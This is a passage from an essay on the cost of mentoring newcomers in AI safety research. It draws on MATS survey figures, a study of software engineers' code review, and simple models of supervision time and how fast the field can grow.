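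The newcomer then has to decide whether to continue. Reliably detecting a three-point gap would take about 2,300 questions in each version. Before agents, the work of writing that many would have been a good reason to stop. An agent can write them overnight, so the newcomer has to ask whether anyone would act differently if the gap were real. If a three-point rise wouldn't change how anyone trains or tests a model, they should stop, however easy it would be to get the answer.

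Doing some of the work by hand is still worthwhile. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep their skills up, even when they know Claude would succeed. A newcomer could write the first experiment of each new type themselves and use an agent for the rest. When the agent writes the code, they can ask it to explain any part they don't understand. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users who still learned the library were the ones who asked for explanations.

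## What training newcomers costs senior researchers

Agents can answer many of a newcomer's questions, but someone with experience still has to judge whether the project is worth doing. Few people can do this well, and most of them have their own research to do. A team that takes on a newcomer therefore needs to know roughly how much senior time the newcomer will use and how much they will give back, either during the project or years later.

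### Where the time goes

Choosing a newcomer takes time before any teaching starts. In winter 2023–24, the most selective mentor at MATS accepted 2.6% of applicants, or about one in 38. If it takes 20 minutes to read an application, that mentor spent nearly 13 hours reading for each fellow they accepted. MATS could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to go through every application to decide who should take the test. Rocket and colleagues report that one mentor in summer 2023 accepted nobody because no applicant was good enough. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, rather than leaving them to each research stream.

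Once a fellow arrives, the mentor has to find a feasible question, hold weekly meetings, read logs and drafts, and later write references. Messages between meetings take only minutes to answer, but several in one morning can leave a mentor with no long stretch for difficult work. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in research, and agents now answer some of the fellows' questions. Pairing is probably the most demanding kind of help, since the senior partner can do nothing else during the session.

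Mentors also give up research time. Of the winter mentors, 95% said an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said one would have taken time from their other fellows. When MATS asked what they would have done that winter without the program, 74% said they would have worked on projects they were already pursuing outside it. A few would have mentored for a different program, so MATS didn't take time from their research.

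Many mentors expected fellows to advance their research agenda, but far fewer said this had happened. MATS thinks first-time mentors expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new to the program. Mentors also gained experience, which may make the next newcomer easier to train. One estimated that the winter program had put them three to six months ahead as a mentor, and planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two.

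### A price for mentors' time

According to fellows, the median mentor spent 2 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was 3 hours, because some mentors spent much more. That is 20 to 30 hours per fellow over the ten-week program.

Mentors' answers to the same survey imply that they valued their time at about $690 an hour. If that rate is right, mentoring one fellow cost $13,800 to $20,700, more than the fellow's stipend of about $12,000 ($30 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks).

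But the rate is very weak evidence. MATS asked mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the help they got from research managers, the staff who follow fellows' progress and take over part of a mentor's supervision. It also asked how many productive hours that help had gained them, and the rate comes from comparing the two answers. MATS's totals and averages imply that only about 15 mentors answered, and the rate leaves out anyone who gained no hours. Mentors may also have valued the help for reasons other than time. If a research manager saved a mentor four hours and also warned them that a fellow was unhappy, the value of the warning would make the mentor's hours look more expensive.

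Fellows' answers to the same questions imply that their time is worth $160 an hour, more than five times their stipend. If mentors overstated the value of their time to the same degree, the real rate would be about $130 an hour and a fellow would cost $2,600 to $3,900. That correction is a guess, but it shows how far off the original figure could be.

The hours are more reliable than the dollars, but they leave out selection and probably much of the reading that mentors do alone. They may also overstate meeting time by counting a mentor's one-hour meeting with three fellows as three hours.

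### When a newcomer saves time

We can avoid putting a price on an hour by comparing hours with hours. Suppose a senior researcher works 40 hours a week, and a newcomer gets through a fraction *p* of what the senior would in that time. If the newcomer takes *c* hours of the senior's week, the team's output changes by

change = 40*p* − *c*

in hours of senior work. Output rises only if *p* is greater than *c*/40. At 3 hours a week, the newcomer has to be at least 7.5% as productive as the senior. At 8 hours, which is plausible for someone who needs a lot of help and whose drafts need careful reading, the threshold is 20%.

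These thresholds are harder to meet than they sound, because a newcomer may produce nothing useful in the first few weeks. As an invented example, suppose *p* starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each week, and the mentor spent 20 hours on selection and preparation before the newcomer arrived. After ten weeks, the newcomer has produced the equivalent of 36 hours of senior work and taken 50 hours of the mentor's time. The mentor breaks even in the thirteenth week. Numbers like these would explain why mentors in a ten-week program found that their agendas had advanced less than they hoped, and why an extension of 6 to 12 months can make the same fellow worth having.

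The team also has to want the newcomer's work. A fellow who spends ten weeks on a throwaway project has a *p* of nearly zero, even if they learn a lot about choosing experiments. Now that agents can do many routine tasks, a newcomer adds only what an agent could not have done with the same hours of the senior researcher's attention.

Software managers know a version of this problem as Brooks's law. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had led the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the new people, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so growing from five people to eight raises the number of pairs from 10 to 28. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and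 it applies to projects with little time left. A safety team with a paper due in six weeks shouldn't take on a fellow to help finish it, but training the same fellow could be worthwhile for the following year's work.

### Engineers who sat near their teammates

Few studies measure both what juniors gain and what seniors lose in the same workplace. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) measures both, using records from software engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there must review and comment on new code before it goes live, and these comments are a large part of how juniors learn.

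Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the teams that sat together received 24% more comments on each program. Those teams might have differed in other ways, but the gap fell to 7% when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home, which suggests that most of it came from sitting together. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, because the closures affected their distance from both kinds of team in much the same way. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates raised feedback by about 18%, with most of the increase going to engineers who were young or new to the company.

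This reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, seniors who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main product than seniors on split teams, a large difference given that engineers typically wrote about two. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. Junior engineers wrote as many programs in either arrangement.

A similar pattern returned when the company asked people to come back to the office three days a week. Engineers whose teammates worked at the same site wrote 12% fewer programs than those with distant teammates, and experienced engineers accounted for the drop. Engineers new to the company became 2.7 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug if their team was on site. Across all engineers, 3.5% of programs had a serious bug.

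Some of the gains seem to have lasted. While everyone was working from home and getting similar feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their team introduced fewer bugs than those who hadn't. That would fit with their having learned something, but the company has no records of code quality from before the offices closed, so they may have been better engineers all along.

Twelve percent of a 40-hour week is nearly five hours, more than twice the median contact time at MATS. This suggests that counting only meetings underestimates the time supervision takes. But people who sit together also chat and get drawn into each other's problems, so teaching may not explain all of the lost output. "Experienced" here could mean as little as 17 months at the company, and the number of programs is a poor measure of their quality. The study also didn't test anything as open-ended as choosing a research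 question.

The company didn't keep all the benefits of the training either. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the engineers who had sat with their team had left for a better job, compared with a sixth of those on split teams. While the offices were closed and juniors were harder to train, under a third of the company's new engineers were younger than 29, compared with more than half before the closures and after the offices reopened.

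### Hiring people who need little help

Alignment organisations seem to respond to a shortage of supervision by favouring candidates who need little of it. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and found that many technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the money to hire them. These organisations therefore looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. They also relied heavily on the opinion of someone who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare.

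Interviewees often found a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people. These trials would help employers, but newcomers would learn less, since four weeks is barely long enough to finish a small project and see how it turned out.

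MATS describes its report as a summary of impressions, and it talked to fewer people in governance than in technical research. Lack of supervision also wasn't the only obstacle, since some large organisations had senior staff with time to spare but couldn't get approval to hire more people.

It is sensible for each organisation to hire only researchers who can already work independently, but if they all do, nobody trains the next group. An employer that trains a junior researcher may lose them to another safety team. The field still benefits when that happens, so charitable funders have a reason to pay for training that a single employer wouldn't.

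Many people are already looking for supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If they all took jobs where each senior supervised three juniors, they would need about 670 to 830 seniors. In early 2024, MATS estimated that the whole field had around 500 technical researchers, including juniors. The field has grown since then, and some people do more than one fellowship, but the gap is still large. Both the review and MATS report that experienced mentors are hard to find, though the review relies partly on the same interviews.

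### Doubts about the shortage

Some people in the field doubt that mentors are so scarce. Programs keep finding new ones, and plenty of researchers seem happy to give a newcomer half an hour a week. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by one of the people who built MATS, reports that mentor applications to the program have been growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than fellow applications (1.8-fold). MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

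Funding has sometimes been a tighter limit than the supply of mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford to give most mentors as many fellows as they had asked for, even though it had already cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 extra fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also notes that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that a lack of mentors isn't what limits them.

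These facts are evidence against a general shortage of people willing to mentor. Good mentors may still be scarce, since the 73% of mentor applicants that MATS turned down may have had little research experience or an agenda that MATS thought unpromising. Half an hour a week for three months is also a much smaller commitment than supervising a new employee for two years. So there is probably a real shortage of long-term supervision and of advice on which questions to work on, while the shortage of mentors for short projects is probably exaggerated. A program could test this fairly easily by accepting some of the mentors it would otherwise narrowly reject and comparing their fellows' later work with that of other fellows.

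### How fast supervision lets a field grow

Today's newcomers are also the main source of future mentors, which limits how fast the field can grow. If each senior trains *k* people who stay in the field and are ready to mentor after *T* years, the number of seniors grows each year by

growth = (1 + *k*)^(1/*T*) − 1

For example, suppose each senior trains three people over three years and all three stay. One senior becomes four, so the group can grow by at most about 59% a year. The rate falls quickly if people leave or take longer to become good mentors:

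| Years until a trainee can mentor | One of three stays | Two of three stay | All three stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 73% | 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 44% | 59% |
| 5 | 15% | 25% | 32% |

*AI safety undervalues founders* discusses how the field could become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. If the number of seniors grew by 59% a year, it would increase 40-fold in that time. A 10-fold increase would require growth of about 33% a year, which is possible if two of the three trainees stay and are ready after three years, but not if they take five. The number of researchers MATS has placed in the field has been growing by about 25% a year.

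Recruiting experienced scientists from other fields could raise the limit. They already know how to choose experiments and supervise people, so they may need only months to become useful mentors. Senior researchers could also train more than three people each, although the people MATS interviewed said that quality drops when one person supervises too many.

The calculation also assumes that trainees become as good at judging research as the people who trained them. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic argued that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The post's author disagreed, pointing to rising coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements. They were partly talking about different skills, since someone can be excellent at running experiments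 but bad at judging which ones matter. A researcher who supervises other people's projects needs to be able to judge both whether an experiment matters and whether it is run well.

### Research managers

MATS has tried to save mentors' time by giving part of their work to research managers. It tested the idea in autumn 2023 with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. Every week a staff member asked each fellow how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez, then sent Perez a summary. Perez said these notes provided almost all of the value of the individual check-ins. Every MATS fellow now works with its research management team. The Existential Risk Alliance divided the work similarly in its 2023 fellowship, with mentors providing subject expertise and research managers overseeing the project.

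Mentors saved less time than Perez's enthusiasm suggests. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor gained 4 productive hours over the program, or 24 minutes a week. The mean was 8.9 hours. Fellows gained about 1,200 hours in total, compared with 130 for mentors.

This is probably because research managers mostly did things that mentors wouldn't have done. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the time themselves, 57% said "probably not". One mentor said that small problems came up in the manager's weekly meetings that the mentor would have noticed much later or not at all. One fellow realized through a manager's questions that they were always short of sleep. So research managers seem to improve supervision without saving mentors much time.

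Research managers who report to mentors may also change what fellows are willing to admit. Rocket and colleagues say that fellows sometimes hid their problems from mentors, who helped decide whether they could continue in the program. So in summer 2023, MATS had coaches who didn't share what fellows told them with anyone evaluating the fellows. A research manager who reports to the mentor every week can't offer the same privacy. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, but fellows may still feel some pressure to agree.

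Research managers are themselves hard to find. Forty percent of the mentors who had one suggested that their manager could use more research experience. In *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, MATS asks for two to five years of experience in research, mentoring, or managing projects or people. Hiring experienced managers from other industries would add to the field's capacity to supervise, but a researcher who takes the job has less time for research, which offsets part of the time mentors save.

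### Group meetings and recent trainees

Group meetings save time more directly. If a mentor meets three fellows together for an hour and then each alone for 20 minutes, the meetings take two hours a week instead of the three needed for separate one-hour meetings. But the individual time matters, because a fellow may not want to explain in front of others that they have been stuck for a week, and a detailed problem with one project can bore everyone else. One winter mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows. Group time is best for decisions that the others can learn from, such as whether to believe a surprising result.

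Someone who has recently finished their own training can take over another part of the work. Suppose a fellow needs three hours of help a week, and a second-year researcher provides two of them. The senior now spends one hour, so the fellow has to be only 2.5% as productive as the senior to make up for the senior's lost time. The team also loses the second-year researcher's time. If they are half as productive as the senior, their two hours equal one senior hour, which raises the threshold for the whole team to 5%. That is still lower than the 7.5% required when the senior provides all three hours. The second-year researcher also gets practice at supervising, which could shorten the time before they take on fellows of their own.

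Feldon and colleagues found that doctoral students' progress was more closely associated with active participation by postdocs than with the professor's involvement, which suggests that newcomers may lose little from this arrangement. However, MATS alumni were among the leaders of the winter program's discussion groups, and many fellows wanted stronger guidance than they got. A recent trainee can help fix a broken experiment but has seen few projects through to the end. The senior researcher should therefore use the remaining hour to consider whether the question is worth asking and whether it's time to stop.

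Putting the two juniors at neighbouring desks also helps. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as working in another state. Having even one teammate in another building was associated with 14.5% less feedback among the people who still sat together, probably because the whole team then met by video.
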